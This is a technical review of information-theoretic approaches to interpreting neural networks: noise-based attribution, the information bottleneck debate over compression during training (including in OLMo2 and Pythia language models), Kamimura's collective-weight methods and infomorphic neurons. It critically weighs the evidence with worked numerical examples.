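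Bian and colleagues studied two tasks in GPT-2 small. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. On the first task, their method was better than three others at recovering the attention heads that earlier studies had identified. On the second, it did worse than ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, and it also did worse when only a few heads could be kept. They suggest that the second task is harder for their method because it has many correct answers, but they did not test this. When they selected connections instead of heads, their method did better than ACDC on both tasks.

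GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights and about 2.2 million connections in this description. On this model, the noise method performed about as well as an existing gradient-based method, and better when the circuit kept between 30,000 and 70,000 connections.

Their λ values are safer to read as a ranking than as amounts of information. Their formula for a whole circuit does not follow from their formula for a single activation, and it takes the logarithm of a negative number.

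### What the scores depend on

The number of bits depends on the noise distribution. If the activation in the worked example had a mean of 1 instead of 3, half transmission would carry 3.34 bits instead of 1.18. *Explaining Representation by Mutual Information* (Gu, 2021), which maps decision-related and redundant information in photographs of birds, attributes inaccurate estimates to the need to specify such a distribution. Schulz and colleagues measure the mean and standard deviation instead of inventing them, but the result still depends on which inputs they measure. Bian and colleagues use prompts from a single task, so if every prompt needs the same thing from a head, the noise will closely resemble the head's normal output and the head may look dispensable.

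The choice of layer also affects the map, because later layers of an image classifier have fewer locations, which makes the map blurrier. Zhu and colleagues' method avoids noise but still has this problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, moving from layer 3 to layer 9 of CLIP improved the drop in match score for words from 2.37 to 0.42 but worsened it for pictures from 0.69 to 0.90. No single layer was best for both, so comparing maps from several layers makes sense.

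Noisy activations may also differ from any the network normally receives. At half transmission, for example, the variance over pictures is half the normal variance, and independent noise breaks up patterns across activations. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture does not generally keep the original mean and variance. Bian and colleagues point out that other replacements, such as zeros or averages, can be implausible as well. An area may therefore get a high score because the network handles noise there badly. This problem affects a score of zero less, since the noise did not change the prediction.

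*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead trains an image transformer with bottlenecks that limit the information attention adds to each patch's representation. The network learns to work within these limits, but the maps then describe this new network rather than an existing one.

A network may still use an area that scores zero bits when no noise is added, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. If a photograph contains two similar monkeys, for example, the optimiser can save bits by keeping one and replacing the other with noise, and which one it keeps may depend on random variation. In a transformer, attention may also have copied information from one position to another before the bottleneck, so the original position can score zero even though the prediction depends on what was there.

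Ablating components one at a time can make two redundant components both look unnecessary. Optimising all the noise together avoids this, because the search has to keep at least one of them to preserve the prediction. If one scores zero, an experimenter can check whether the network can also use it by replacing the other with noise and running the search again.

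## Does a network learn by discarding information about its inputs?

Schulz and colleagues took the objective behind their heatmaps from the information bottleneck, a method for deciding which information about an input to keep. The same method is the basis of a theory of how neural networks learn. According to this theory, training first increases the information each layer holds about the correct answer, then removes information about the input that the answer doesn't require, and this removal is why networks do well on new examples.

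### The trade-off between detail and relevance

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, set out to define relevant information, which Shannon had deliberately left out of his theory. Their main example is speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and is enough for someone who needs only the words, but identifying the speaker requires different details. Existing theory required researchers to specify in advance how bad each possible error was. Tishby and colleagues instead introduced a second variable Y, such as the transcript or the speaker's identity, and defined relevant information as information about Y.

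For an input X, the method looks for the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the information T keeps about the input, and I(T;Y) is the information it keeps about the target. The constant β is the most bits about the input worth keeping to gain one bit about the target. At β = 0, the best T treats all inputs alike. As β grows, T keeps more detail.

Suppose half of a set of pictures show fur, half show a cat, and the two features match in 90% of the pictures. Let X be whether there is fur and Y whether there is a cat. An optimal T is then a copy of X with some random errors, and β determines how many:

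| β | Errors in T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Bits about Y per bit about X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 or less | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | – |
| 1.62 | 25% | 0.189 bits | 0.119 bits | 0.63 |
| 1.79 | 11% | 0.500 bits | 0.303 bits | 0.61 |
| infinite | 0% | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.53 |

The information plane plots I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. Each row of the table is a point on its frontier, which shows the most information about the target that any representation can hold for a given amount of information about the input. In this example the frontier flattens as it rises, because each additional bit about fur adds less information about cats than the one before.

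For problems with more possible inputs, Tishby and colleagues derived a formula for the best assignment of inputs to values of T:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z] exp(−β D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)])

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence D measures how much the target's distribution given the input x differs from its distribution given the value t, so inputs that give similar distributions tend to share a value. Because p(t) and p(y|t) depend on the assignment, one starts with a guess and recalculates until the probabilities stop changing. The method requires the joint probabilities of X and Y, which researchers rarely know outside artificial problems.

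### Why discarding information might help

A representation T is sufficient if it holds all the information the input X has about the target Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). It is also minimal if it holds as little other information about the input as possible. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that exact minimal sufficient representations exist only for special distributions, which is why Tishby and colleagues settled for a trade-off between the two properties.

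Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby constructed a task for which they knew a minimal sufficient representation. The 12 binary inputs stood for 12 points on a sphere, and rotating the sphere did not change the probability of either label. The 4,096 possible patterns therefore fell into 64 groups, and all patterns in a group had the same label probabilities. A representation that records only the group needs at most 6 bits instead of 12 and loses no information about the label.

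A network trained on 5% of the patterns, or about 205 examples, has no evidence about the other 95% if it treats every pattern as a separate case. If it treats each group as one case, it has about three examples per group on average. This is why researchers expected a minimal sufficient representation to do well on new examples. But a network could also get down to 6 bits by merging patterns with different labels, which would make its predictions worse, so a fall in I(X;T) is a good sign only if I(T;Y) stays high.

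### Two phases in a small network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained tanh networks with up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. They repeated the training 50 times, each time with different starting weights and a different random 85% of the patterns. To measure information, they sorted each neuron's activations into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they slowly lost information about the input while mostly continuing to gain information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting phase and the compression phase. By the end of training, the layers were very close to the frontier. But when the networks learned from only 5% of the patterns, the layers also lost a lot of information about the label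 during the compression phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to randomness in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights after each small, random batch of examples. Early on, most batches move the weights in similar directions. After about 350 epochs in these networks, the errors were small and differences between batches outweighed the average adjustment, so the weights moved almost at random. Compression began at about the same time. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement leads to the most disordered weights that still keep the error low. They expected such weights to maximize H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when T is known. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) is fixed, the information about the input would fall.

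They used the same idea to explain why extra layers speed up learning. They argued that the number of steps grows exponentially with the amount of information that random movement must remove. If removing an amount a takes eᵃ steps, one layer needs about 400 steps to remove 6 units, while three layers that remove 2 units each need about 22 in total. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer still held too little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers had all of it at the output within 400 epochs. This fits their argument, but the deeper network also had more weights and could compute more complicated functions.

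They also concluded that attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless", because random movement can produce a huge number of different networks that perform equally well. This is a good reason not to expect a neuron to have the same role in every training run. But a neuron can still have a role in a particular network, and the ablation experiments in earlier sections found neurons that a network clearly depended on.

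Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information only on small artificial tasks. For handwritten digits, they checked only that the weight updates became mostly random, and inferred that compression would follow.

### Compression without good performance, and the reverse

Saxe and colleagues disputed that deep networks generally go through these two phases, that compression causes good performance on new examples, and that randomness in training causes compression.

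Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the original result with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input increased throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and when they estimated the information with kernel and nearest-neighbour methods. Large weights push tanh activations towards −1 and 1, where they fall into the same bins. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so many continue to spread out.

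They also found that compression and performance did not go together:

| | Does well on new examples | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the input falls | Original tanh network | Tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Information about the input does not fall | ReLU network, some linear networks | Linear networks with as many examples as inputs |

The linear networks have no nonlinear activation function, so Saxe and colleagues could calculate their information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise. Estimation error therefore can't explain why these networks showed no compression, but the result still depends on the assumed noise.

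When they calculated each adjustment from the whole training set instead of a random batch, the tanh networks still compressed. They also pointed out a gap in the theoretical argument. Random training may produce disordered weights, meaning that different training runs end with different weights. But H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input in a single network with fixed weights, and there is no general reason why variation between runs should increase it. Together, the argument and the experiment are strong evidence that random batches did not cause the compression in these networks.

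Still, networks probably do discard some information. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were only noise. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the relevant ones increased. There was no separate compression phase, and the total information about the input did not fall. Measuring information about particular properties of the input therefore reveals more about what a network discards than measuring I(X;T) for the whole input.

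ReLU networks can compress too. Gabrié and colleagues trained larger networks, with a mix of ReLU and linear layers of up to 1,000 neurons, to recover one hidden yes-or-no property from 500 correlated inputs. They calculated the information with a formula that did not involve bins. After a brief rise at the start, information about the input fell in every hidden layer, and the network was 99.1% accurate on new examples. They took this as support for a claim they attribute to Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, that compression can occur without an activation function that levels off at both ends. However, compression was not stronger in deeper layers, and they found no clear link between compression and performance.

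### When a network really loses information

Goldfeld and colleagues looked for compression in their noisy networks, where the noise makes it hard for later layers to distinguish two inputs with very similar activations.

Their simplest example is one tanh neuron with four equally common inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The neuron has to separate 3 from the rest. As its weight grows, the activations for the four inputs first move apart, then those for −3, −1 and 1 come together again near the lower limit of tanh. With little noise, four distinct activations carry about 2 bits about the input. That falls to 1.5 bits when two of them merge, and to 0.811 bits when the third joins them. The label also has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the neuron retains the information about the label and almost nothing else about the input. With more noise, the three activations are indistinguishable from the start,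 and the information only rises as the weight grows.

Goldfeld and colleagues then added noise to the tanh network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had studied. The network's information about the input again rose and then fell, and it fell as the activations gathered into clusters. When they doubled the noise, the clusters still formed but the information hardly fell, so the size of the fall depends on the amount of noise even when the noise is part of the network.

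They also trained a version with a penalty that kept the weights from pushing neurons to the limits of tanh. Apart from small early fluctuations, compression disappeared. This network was 98% accurate on new examples, compared with 97% for the one that compressed. The difference is too small to show that compression does harm, but the network did generalize well without it. In the network that compressed, the error on new examples began to rise after about 3,200 epochs, while two of its layers were still compressing.

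Quantised networks, which round their activations to a limited set of values, avoid the arbitrary choice of bins. For example, the earlier tanh neuron, with inputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, might round its activations to 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. At a weight of 1, the four inputs produce different values and the neuron carries 2 bits. At a weight of 20, the three largest inputs all round to 1, so the neuron carries only 0.811 bits. The network really does lose this information, because later layers receive only the rounded value, and one can calculate the loss exactly.

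A wide layer is much less likely to lose information this way, since two pictures become indistinguishable only if every neuron gives them the same rounded value. In a network for handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each neuron's activations into just two bins. The hidden layers still held close to the maximum of 13.3 bits of information about the 10,000 test pictures throughout training. The binned information in most individual neurons of one layer fell, and the activations for pictures of the same digit moved closer together. These changes may be important to what the network has learned, but I(X;T) for the whole layer does not reveal them.

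### Building the bottleneck into training

The dispute concerns networks that nobody designed to compress. Researchers can also make compression part of the training objective, as Alemi, Fischer and colleagues did in *Deep variational information bottleneck* (2017). For each input, the early layers of such a network output a mean m and a standard deviation s for every neuron in the bottleneck layer. The network draws the neuron's activation at random from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the later layers predict the target from the result. Training minimises

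prediction error + β × average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t))

where r is a fixed distribution, typically a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In this version β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means more compression. For a single neuron, the divergence in bits is

(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²) / (2 ln 2)

If m is 0 and s is 1 for every input, the penalty is zero and the neuron carries no information. If m is 2 for pictures of cats and −2 for all others, with s still at 1, the penalty is 2.89 bits. But the neuron can carry at most 1 bit about the picture, because it only distinguishes two groups of pictures. The penalty is an upper bound on I(X;T), like the one Schulz and colleagues used for their heatmaps, and it can be loose. The prediction error gives a lower bound on I(T;Y), as it does for a probe.

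Deco, Finnoff and Zimmermann used the same kind of trade-off in 1995, with a small number of classes instead of Gaussian activations. Such a bottleneck can show how little information about the input a task requires, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such a representation.

### Language models

Conklin and colleagues used soft-entropy estimates to look for the two phases in language models. They focused on OLMo2, a family of models with published copies from many stages of training. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each copy and estimated how much information the activations at each position contained about the text up to that position (I(X;T), which they call complexity) and about the text after it (I(T;Y), which they call expressivity). Long passages almost never repeat, so they limited X and Y to between one and four tokens each. They averaged the results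 over all the layers, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had plotted each layer separately.

In the model with 7 billion weights, information about the next token increased early in training, during the fitting phase. For most of the remaining training, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. This second phase began as the model's improvement at predicting text started to level off. The 32-billion-weight model also went through both phases. The 1-billion-weight model completed the fitting phase, but then fluctuated and moved slowly away from the frontier that Conklin and colleagues had drawn. They found the same two phases in the 7-billion-weight model with two other collections of text.

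When X and Y were three or four tokens long, the compression phase reduced information about both the input and the target, whereas the theory predicts a loss only for the input. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the text before a position and the text after it are so alike that a model can't compress one without the other. That is plausible, but it means that these models discarded relevant information too.

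The number of weights does not by itself determine which models compress. In another family of models, called Pythia, one with 1.4 billion weights went through both phases, while one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues point to the amount of training data, which was about 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. The smaller Pythia model therefore had about 210 tokens per weight, the larger one 43, and the small OLMo2 model 4,000. A model may need enough data to begin compressing and enough weights to continue, but three models from two families are too few to establish this.

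### Is the compression optimal?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that training brings language models close to optimal compression. They measure this by dividing expressivity by complexity and treat a ratio of 1 as optimal.

They could calculate the actual frontier only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they used the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y) instead. If T depends on the text only through X, no model can lie above this line, by the data processing inequality. But the frontier can be well below it. In the fur example, a representation with 0.5 bits about the input can hold at most 0.303 bits about the target, while the line puts the limit at 0.5.

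A model near the looser line must be at least as near the frontier, so using that line does not weaken the claim that the model is near the frontier. However, the looser line makes the ratio a poor measure of optimality. Every representation in the fur table is optimal, but the ratio ranges from 0.53 to 0.63, and the highest ratio is for a representation that has lost most of its information about cats.

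A more serious problem is that the activations depend on all the preceding text, while X includes at most the last four tokens. The activations can therefore contain information about the next word that comes from earlier text and is not in X. I(T;Y) can then be greater than I(X;T), so the line is no longer a limit. Sparse data may explain the four-token estimates that crossed it, as Conklin and colleagues suggest, but the true values could cross it too.

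Rare sequences can also push the ratio towards 1. If every sequence in the sample occurs only once, each has a single activation vector, whether it comes before or after the position. The soft-entropy method then subtracts the same average entropy from the total in both cases, so the two estimates are equal and the ratio is exactly 1, even for an untrained model. Conklin and colleagues found ratios closer to 1 for longer sequences, which rarity would also produce. Their estimates were stable for up to three tokens, which is somewhat reassuring, but repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show more directly how much of the ratio is an artefact.

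Conklin and colleagues estimate the entropy of a model's activations on a particular sample of text, and keep the sample the same so that they can compare models. They do not claim that this estimate is the true entropy. The method is reasonable for tracking one model through training, but it gives weaker support for a claim about an absolute optimum.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared their measures with the average scores of 47 models on six benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The rank correlations, for sequences of one token, were as follows:

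| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is how much the activations reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. Its correlation was the strongest, but also the easiest to explain without the bottleneck theory. In the data Conklin and colleagues used, the preferred answers were often the more correct or relevant ones. A model whose activations distinguish good answers from bad ones is likely to do well on tests that require good answers.

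The correlation of 0.52 is more relevant to the theory, and it is notable because the researchers measured compression on general web text instead of the benchmark questions. The ratio had almost no correlation (0.07) with a benchmark for following precise instructions, while preference information had a correlation of 0.39.

This doesn't show that compression improves performance. The 47 models come from six families, and models in the same family share much of their design and data, so they provide less evidence than 47 independent models would. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations adjusted for the number of weights, but newer models may still both compress more and score higher because their developers used more or better data.

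They suggest that developers could use the ratio to decide when to stop training or which saved copy of a model to keep, but leave testing this for future work. Such a test would give stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, since the saved copies would share the same design and differ mainly in how long they had trained.

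## Can training for more mutual information make a network easier to interpret?

Kamimura's 2019 method for making networks easier to interpret first increases the information that the hidden neurons hold about the input, then simplifies the network. This is almost the reverse of the information bottleneck, which favours representations that discard information not needed to predict the target.

### Why he increases information first

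Many attempts to interpret networks start by shrinking them, on the assumption that a simpler network is easier to understand. Kamimura objects that each remaining part may then hold too much information. For example, a network with separate neurons for cats and cars is larger than one with a single neuron for both, but easier to interpret. He adds that researchers mostly used simplification to improve performance on new examples, and that the resulting network depends on the starting weights and the strength of the penalty.

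He has a related objection to training a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Even if someone can interpret the student, the teacher may reach the same answers in a different way.

His alternative is to collapse the trained network itself. In an earlier method, the "neural compressor", he multiplied the weights of all the layers together, leaving one weight for each input-output pair. But networks that used these weights performed considerably worse than the originals. He concluded that the collapse was losing information, so one should put as much information as possible into the network beforehand.

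### Information between patterns and neurons

Kamimura measures the information between the input patterns and the neurons of the first hidden layer. For pattern s and neuron j, he starts with the squared distance between the pattern's values xₖ and the neuron's weights wⱼₖ, and converts the distances into firing probabilities:

d(j,s) = Σₖ (xₖ − wⱼₖ)²

p(j|s) = exp(−d(j,s)/σ) / Σᵢ exp(−d(i,s)/σ)

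The closest neuron gets the highest probability, and σ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The information is

I = −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j) + Σₛ p(s) Σⱼ p(j|s) log p(j|s)

where p(j) is the average of p(j|s) over all patterns. This is the uncertainty about which neuron fires, minus what remains once the pattern is known. Information is therefore highest when the neurons fire equally often overall but each responds only to its own group of patterns. With two neurons and four equally common patterns, some possible cases are:

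| Behaviour of the two neurons | Uncertainty about the neuron | Uncertainty once the pattern is known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to its own two patterns | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, but with 90% probability | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| One responds to three patterns, the other to one | 0.811 bits | 0 bits | 0.811 bits |
| One responds to all four patterns | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
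| Both respond equally to every pattern | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

This measure treats the layer as if only one neuron fired at a time, much as Deco, Finnoff and Zimmermann treated theirs in 1995, so it cannot exceed log n for n neurons. It differs from the I(X;T) of a whole layer, which is infinite or constant in most deterministic networks.

The mutual information also depends on σ. Suppose there is one input, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two neurons with weights of 0 and 1. The information is 0.16 bits at σ = 1 and 0.87 bits at σ = 0.25, although the weights are the same. Kamimura adjusted σ to increase the information in one of his experiments.

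### Collapsing a network into one table

Calculating and maximising this quantity directly is difficult, so Kamimura uses a self-organising map, an older method with a similar effect. The full procedure is:

1. Train the map. For each pattern, the neuron with the closest weights wins and moves its weights towards the pattern. Neurons near the winner on the map move too, but less.
2. Train a deeper network that contains this layer to predict the target.
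3. Multiply the weights along every path from an input to an output and add up the products. If an input reaches the output through two neurons, with weights of 2 and 1 going in and 0.5 and −3 coming out, the result is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−3) = −2.
4. Use the results as starting weights for a network without hidden layers, and train that network.
5. Repeat with different starting weights and training samples, and average the results of step 3.

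Kamimura calls the products collective weights. He averages them because each training run produces a different network, and he sees no reason to interpret only the most accurate one. A related study, *Collective Interpretation and Potential Joint Information Maximization*, similarly averages weights for data on young people's participation in rebellion and extracts a single feature.

Multiplying the layers together before averaging across runs makes sense because two runs that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons have identical products, whereas averaging each layer separately would mix unrelated neurons. However, the average may still not describe any of the networks. If half of the runs rely on one input and half on another, the average shows both inputs at half strength.

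### Glass and pregnancy

Kamimura's first data set contains 214 pieces of glass. The network has to tell window glass from other glass using the refractive index and the amounts of eight elements. He added artificial examples of the rarer kind to balance the two. The second contains 25 facts about each of 1,000 customers, and the network has to predict which of them are pregnant. These are the average error rates over ten runs, counting the input and output as layers:

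| Data | Layers | Ordinary network | With the map | Collapsed, ordinary | Collapsed, with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 3 | 0.0167 | 0.0074 | 0.0407 | 0.0352 |
| Glass | 4 | 0.0278 | 0.0074 | 0.0444 | 0.0352 |
| Glass | 5 | 0.0204 | 0.0111 | 0.0519 | 0.0333 |
| Pregnancy | 3 | 0.1767 | 0.1600 | 0.1653 | 0.1573 |
| Pregnancy | 4 | 0.1867 | 0.1553 | 0.1667 | 0.1600 |
| Pregnancy | 5 | 0.1780 | 0.1560 | 0.1640 | 0.1580 |

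The map reduced the error in every row, both before and after the collapse, but on the glass data the reduction was only a few mistakes. Each test set had 54 pieces, for a total of 540 over ten runs. With three layers, the map reduced the total from 9 mistakes to 4. After five layers were collapsed, it reduced the total from 28 to 18. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was about 0.025 after this collapse, both with and without the map, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

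The gain for deep networks is clearer on the pregnancy data, where the map reduced the total mistakes with four layers from 280 to 233 out of 1,500. After the collapse of five layers, the total was 246 without the map and 237 with it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers, made 244 mistakes.

The increase in information may not have caused these gains. Kamimura achieved it partly by adding neurons, which raises the maximum of log n for n neurons, but a wider layer can also compute more functions. He chose the number of neurons that performed best on new examples, which makes the reported errors too low unless he used separate data to choose. His plotted information values also stay far below the maximum. For the glass data, they reach only about 1.6 with up to 100 neurons, no more than five equally used and perfectly selective neurons would give. For the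 pregnancy data, they reach only about 0.3 with up to 200 neurons. Most neurons therefore did not have a group of patterns to themselves.

On the glass data, collapsing the network affected the number of mistakes more than the map did. With the map, the five-layer network made 6 mistakes and its collapsed version made 18, so the collapsed network lacks much of what made the deep one accurate. On the pregnancy data, the deep network made 234 mistakes and the collapsed one 237. A network without hidden layers can do that task almost as well, so the hidden layers contribute little that needs explaining.

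### What collapsed weights leave out

Multiplying weights would be exact if every neuron simply passed on its weighted sum, but most neurons first apply a nonlinear function, which collective weights ignore. For example, the two ReLU neurons from the section on probes output A + B and max(0, A + B − 1). Subtracting twice the second from the first gives the exclusive-or of A and B. A and B each have a collective weight of 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1. A does lower the output by 1 when B is 1, as this weight implies, but it raises the output by 1 when B is 0.

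The map layer adds another complication. In the information measure, a neuron with a weight of 0.5 responds most to an input of 0.5 and less to 0 or 1, but when the input is multiplied by that same weight, a larger input always has a larger effect.

Increasing the information in the hidden neurons can't fix either problem, because the collapse removes the nonlinear computation. The error rates don't measure how much of that computation is lost, since Kamimura retrains the collapsed network before scoring it. A more informative test would be to compare the collective weights' predictions with the deep network's answers before retraining, or to change one input and check whether the deep network responds as the weights predict.

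Kamimura's main evidence for the collective weights is that they resemble the correlations between each input and the target. In the glass data, where magnesium had the strongest correlation, the collective weights were close to the correlations overall, while an ordinary network without hidden layers gave more weight to refractive index and aluminium. Logistic regression weights also differed from the correlations, which Kamimura attributes to the inputs being correlated with one another.

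This is a weak test because anyone can calculate the correlations without a network. Agreement with the correlations may even be misleading. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and the target is a copy of the first. The second input also has a correlation of 0.8 with the target, but a network that has learned the task can ignore it. The correct weight for the second input is then zero, so a weight that matched its correlation would misdescribe the network. Kamimura acknowledges that future work should examine where the method differs from linear correlations and whether the weights explain what the data mean.

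### Changes in the method

In *Supposed Maximum Mutual Information for Improving Generalization and Interpretation*, Kamimura (2019) uses another version of the method, which calculates information from the sizes of the weights instead of from responses to patterns. Information is then highest when each input connects to only one hidden neuron, so at intervals during training he keeps each input's strongest weight and reduces the others to almost nothing. With nine inputs and ten neurons, this would keep 9 of 90 weights each time. This is very close to pruning, although he originally argued that one should increase information before simplifying.

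*Minimum interpretation by autoencoder-based serial and enhanced mutual information production* (Kamimura, 2020) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The method first pushes the hidden neurons toward firing equally often, then strengthens their specific responses. On data about glass, office equipment and pulsars, the collective weights again showed simple linear relations.

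Kamimura and Kitajima (2022), in *Forced Selective Information Reduction for Interpreting Multi-Layered Neural Networks*, reversed the first step. They argued that people choose the variables in business data and may choose them badly, so a network should not rely on them too early. Their "selective information" is

Σ (1 − |w| / largest |w|)

which is zero when all weights are equally large and highest when only one differs from zero. During the first third of training, they made the weights more even. For the rest, they strengthened the contrast until a few large weights stood out. This quantity depends only on the weights and has no probabilities in it, so it isn't mutual information, and a large weight on an input that never varies counts as much as any other.

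They tested the method on 100 companies described by six variables, 30 of them held back to test predictions of bankruptcy. The results below are averages over 30 runs, and the last column gives the correlation between each method's weights and the input-target correlations:

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with correlations |
|---|---|---|
| New method, tuned for agreement | 0.885 | 0.970 |
| New method, tuned for accuracy | 0.898 | 0.877 |
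| Ordinary deep network | 0.876 | 0.867 |
| Logistic regression | 0.807 | 0.962 |

The more accurate version of the new method agreed less with the correlations and gave more importance to one input. This is a reason not to measure how well an explanation fits by its agreement with the correlations. The gain in accuracy over the ordinary network amounts to less than one company per test set. Logistic regression came close to matching the correlations here, although it had failed to match them in 2019.

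By 2024, Kamimura had made agreement with the correlations part of his theory. In *Searching for Idealized Prototype Learning for Interpreting Multi-Layered Neural Networks*, he assumes that every deep network has an underlying "prototype", a simple network without hidden layers, and sets the prototype's weights equal to the normalised input-target correlations. He found that tanh networks came closer to this prototype than ReLU networks, and that switching from tanh to ReLU during training improved performance on new examples. Comparing networks with the prototype may be useful for studying training, but it can't show that the prototype exists, because he calculates the prototype from the data and not from the network.

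### Giving each neuron a goal

Maximising information about the input doesn't specify which information a neuron should carry. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues, 2015) proposed stating a neuron's goal in terms of redundant, unique and synergistic information. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2023) turned this proposal into a learning rule and called the resulting networks "infomorphic".

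Each neuron adds up two kinds of input separately. One sum, D, comes from the data, and the other, C, from a context such as the correct label or the activity of other neurons. The neuron then outputs 1 or −1, with probabilities that depend on both sums. In the earlier section on decomposition, the neurons were the sources and the label was the target. Here, D and C are the sources, and the target is the neuron's own output, Y. The neuron's goal is to maximise

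G = g₁R + g₂U_D + g₃U_C + g₄S + g₅H(Y|D,C)

where R is redundancy, U_D and U_C are the unique information of the two sums, S is synergy and H(Y|D,C) is the randomness that neither sum explains. The researcher chooses the five constants.

To train a neuron, they record its sums and outputs for a batch of examples, sort the sums into bins and count how often each combination occurs. From these counts they calculate the five quantities and the direction in which to change the weights. For the weight on data input xₖ, the change is proportional to

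average of f(D,C) × (effect of D on the activation) × xₖ

The factor f depends on the goal and the counts. All of this is available at the neuron, so no error signal has to travel back through the network. The rule requires a redundancy measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the researchers use their own. Some of that measure's terms can be negative.

They tried the rule on three tasks:

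| Task | Data input | Context | Main goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise digits, 10 neurons | The whole image | Whether the image shows the neuron's digit | Redundancy | 89.7% correct; logistic regression 91.9% |
| Encode images of up to 8 bars, 8 neurons | The whole image | The other 7 neurons | Unique information from the image | Almost every neuron learned a different bar |
| Store patterns, 100 neurons | One element of the pattern | The other 99 neurons | Redundancy | 35 patterns; a classical Hopfield network 14 |

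A Hopfield network stores patterns and restores them from incomplete or noisy versions. In the digit task, each neuron is trained to carry the information that the image and the label share. During testing there is no label, and the neuron makes the same calculation as logistic regression, so it could not outperform that method. The digit and memory tasks also needed small rewards for unique information and synergy, because some neurons otherwise settled on a constant output.

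These measurements help diagnose individual neurons. Neurons for easily confused digits had less redundancy and more unique information from the image, so they still responded to features unrelated to their label. In the bar task, two neurons occasionally learned the same bar. Both then had low unique information and high redundancy, so a researcher can identify the fault without looking at the weights.

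### Hidden layers and their goals

When hidden neurons receive only the image and the whole label, they tend to learn the same thing. *What should a neuron aim for?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) adds a third input, the outputs of other neurons in the same layer. The obvious goal is then for each neuron to learn information that the image and the label share but the other neurons do not supply. Three inputs produce 18 kinds of information, so the goal function has 19 constants, one for each kind and one for the unexplained randomness.

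A network with 100 hidden neurons and the obvious goal recognised 92.8% of digits. The researchers ran six automated searches of 1,000 trials each for constants that improved accuracy, and reached 94.9%. With 2,000 hidden neurons, accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation, the usual method of sending error signals back through the layers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network with 100 hidden neurons reached 42.5%, compared with 42.2% for backpropagation. Local goals can therefore come close to backpropagation in a small network with one hidden layer, though 42% is low for CIFAR-10.

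Setting the constants to zero one at a time showed that only four of the 19 were critical for digits. Expressed in words, they tell a neuron to:

- carry information that the image and label share and the other neurons lack,
- avoid information from the image that other neurons already carry and the label does not,
- allow some overlap with other neurons when the information is relevant to the label, and
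- avoid information from the image that can be recovered only by combining it with the label or with the other neurons.

For the photographs, the two most important constants rewarded label-relevant information, including information that other neurons already carried. The researchers infer that redundancy between neurons matters more in this task, but they ran only one search for it.

These neurons' goals are easier to interpret than the features they detect. Knowing that a neuron has the first goal in the list, for example, isn't enough to determine whether it responds to a loop, a vertical stroke or a combination of the two. Schneider and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that other methods examine how a network solves a specific task, while theirs describes the kind of processing a class of tasks requires. In the single-layer digit network, the weights did look like the digits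 when drawn as images, but so did those of logistic regression.

What counts as "redundant" or "unique" information still depends on the chosen measure, and no measure meets every reasonable requirement. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives another proof of this, but cites infomorphic networks as evidence that partial information decomposition is useful in practice. A training goal based on an imperfect measure can still work, though another measure might describe the same neuron differently.

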